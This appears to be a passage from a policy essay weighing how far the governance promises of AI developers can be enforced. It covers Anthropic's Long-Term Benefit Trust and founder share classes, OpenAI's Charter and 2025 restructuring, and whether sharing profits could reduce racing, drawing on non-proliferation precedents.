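This is a lot of money, but it gives the public almost no control. Anthropic would own the fund, and Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its shares wouldn't vote. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. The public could then spend the money as it liked, but it still couldn't outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters however many shares others own.

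People who have something the leader needs can bargain with it rather than rely on its generosity. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, scientists and artists negotiate jointly with AI companies over the use of their work. They could ask for payment and for limits on what a company does with the work. Competition law could be an obstacle here too, so the paper asks regulators to clarify when joint bargaining is legal. The proposal's main weakness is that companies already hold enormous amounts of old text. If AI systems learn to produce most of their own training material, writers will have little to bargain with.

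### OpenAI's Charter and its new structure

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start helping any like-minded, safety-conscious project that nears AGI first. This pledge directly addresses racing. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

That condition may already have been met. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that another year or two of progress at the established rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic's model leads the Artificial Analysis index, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Amodei wrote most of the Charter when he worked at OpenAI. OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, and could argue that it is just as close to AGI or that Anthropic doesn't share its values.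 Nobody outside OpenAI can overrule that judgement, because the Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI can interpret and rewrite.

If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader would lose both a rival and an outside check. OpenAI could reduce that danger by helping only if its researchers could inspect the leader's models and publish what they found.

OpenAI's promise to share its profits was once much like a windfall clause. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the caps going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

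The October 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

Suppose the caps had allowed investors to take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the caps but $260 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from the stake, not counting the extra shares. With these invented numbers, the caps are better for the nonprofit once the total passes about $1.35 trillion. The restructuring therefore gave the nonprofit more if payouts are ordinary and less if they are extremely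 large, the outcome that most worries critics of concentrated power.

The foundation also appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that directors put the company's mission before shareholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

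These officials can take OpenAI to court, which makes this the only one of the companies' promises that elected officials can enforce. But their offices have few people who can judge whether a model is safe. When the restructuring took effect, the boards of the foundation and the company had nearly the same members. The commentator who spoke to Fortune expects that OpenAI might ask to modify the terms.

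OpenAI's earlier structure failed its one serious test. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which had no duty to make money for shareholders, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and its main investor. There is no public case of the new foundation blocking a release that managers wanted, so nobody knows whether it would do better.

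### Anthropic's trust after the listing

TIME reports that during that crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's top lawyer whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the trust because it expected AI to affect the public in ways that ordinary corporate governance handles badly.

The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a single special share, Class T, which lets them elect four of the company's seven directors. The trust can also remove those directors but can't itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If Amodei wanted to release a dangerous model, the trustees could replace the four directors with people who would stop or dismiss him.

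The listing gave the founders a strong counterweight to the trust. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven co-founders' combined ownership at about 10%, but another special share, Class F, gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, even though it is supposed to oversee the company they work for. Employees get votes on special matters like this largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

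Outsiders have long disagreed about how secure the trust is. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, described a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees and said the required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the details were unpublished and stockholders could apparently overrule the trust or abolish it. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that the company couldn't take away the trust's power as long as the trust kept its Class T share. But in June 2026 Fortune described the investors' supermajority as a kill switch. The prospectus has at least made the share classes public.

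The trustees' independence is also open to question. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. He left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and the trust then had three trustees instead of the usual five, as The Information reported. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company, but a trustee who might later want a job there has a reason to avoid a fight with its managers. A long waiting period before trustees could join the company would reduce this conflict of interest.

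Members of the public can't enforce Anthropic's mission just because its AI has harmed them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that duty. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which a pension fund that cared about safety could easily have.

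The trust should become stronger as the founders leave. Their special share will eventually expire, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control until well past the point when Anthropic expects AI to bring the most dramatic change. The founders would then hold most of the power when an independent check matters most. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

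| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A beneficiary, if the contract names one | The parties to the contract | No; no frontier developer is known to have signed |
| OpenAI's Charter | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI | Arguably now, and OpenAI is still competing |
| OpenAI's 2025 structure | The foundation and two attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | No, but the earlier board was overpowered in 2023 |
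| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together | No public clash with the founders |
| Anthropic's benefit fund | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board, within the terms stockholders approve | Too new |

### Did the companies have to change their promises?

Companies that weaken a promise often say they had no choice. OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If a careful company keeps every promise and goes bankrupt, its customers will move to companies that may have promised nothing.

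This is a reasonable defence of dropping promises that would have been ruinous to keep, but companies can easily confuse survival with staying in first place. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its purchase commitments were due within 12 months. If it had stopped training new models for a year, it would probably have lost its lead, but it could still have met those bills and survived. A long pause will be harder once the remaining commitments fall due, because Anthropic needs years of rapid growth to pay for them. By taking on these commitments, it has partly created the pressure that it may later cite as a reason not to stop.

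The defence is also weak for promises that a company could keep without much harm to itself. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy sorted models into safety levels and promised to define each level by the time the company reached the one below. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company hadn't fully defined level 4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the company had set capability thresholds for level 4. But the original promise also covered detailed tests that would warn of the next level, and these were missing. The main version history didn't mention the change to this promise, though a marked-up document linked from it did. Writing the tests may have been difficult, but it wouldn't have put Anthropic out of business.

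Companies could make their promises more credible by deciding in advance when they may break them. For example, a developer could promise to pause unless an independent panel found that a less careful rival was within three months of catching up. The developer could then continue if pausing would let the rival take the lead, but it couldn't make that judgment itself.

### Would a share persuade others to wait?

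Sharing the benefits could also make AI safer by giving rivals less reason to race. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that paying people around the world could reduce hostile competition between countries. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would mean less enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 40% to 25%. The second team loses less if the leader wins, so it has less reason to race, and the leader can be more careful.

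Little direct evidence shows that this works in AI, and one case suggests that money alone won't stop a company from racing. Google owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services. Google gains a great deal when Anthropic succeeds, yet it still races to build better models. The case isn't a perfect test, because Google bought its stake as an investment and never promised to hold back. But if a $100 billion stake doesn't make a company content with second place, a smaller share of future profits probably won't either. A small laggard might accept less, although its founders may care more about building AGI themselves than about the money.

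Governments may also refuse because they doubt that the leader will pay. That doubt is reasonable, since the leader will have the least need to pay once it has won. Suppose a government rates staying behind at 6 points if it receives its promised share and at 1 point if it doesn't, while continuing its own AI programme is worth 4 points. It should accept the offer only if it is more than 60% sure of being paid. If a larger share raised the 6 points to 11, it would need to be only 30% sure. The leader can therefore make up for some distrust by offering more, but a government that fears for its independence may refuse any offer.

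The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and other members promised to help those countries with peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. But many members also had inspections to reassure them about their neighbours or a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so it is hard to tell how much the promised technology mattered.

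Sharing the technology can also help a country catch up. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Powerful AI would be at least as hard to limit to peaceful use, because a model that helps a country's engineers write software can also help them build a rival model. Sharing finished products, such as medicines, carries much less of this risk, as does sharing money, unless the recipient spends it on chips.

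North Korea shows what can happen when neither side trusts the other. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. The reactors were never finished, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Even so, the plutonium freeze lasted about eight years, far longer than any AI developer's lead.

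A leader that wants others to wait should therefore pay them while they wait, rather than promise them a fortune after it wins. It could transfer shares every few months to an account outside its control, as long as inspectors confirmed that the recipient wasn't training a frontier model. Either side could then withdraw if the other cheated, without having lost much. The recipients still couldn't stop the leader, so a country that cared mainly about its independence would also want some say over what the leader built.
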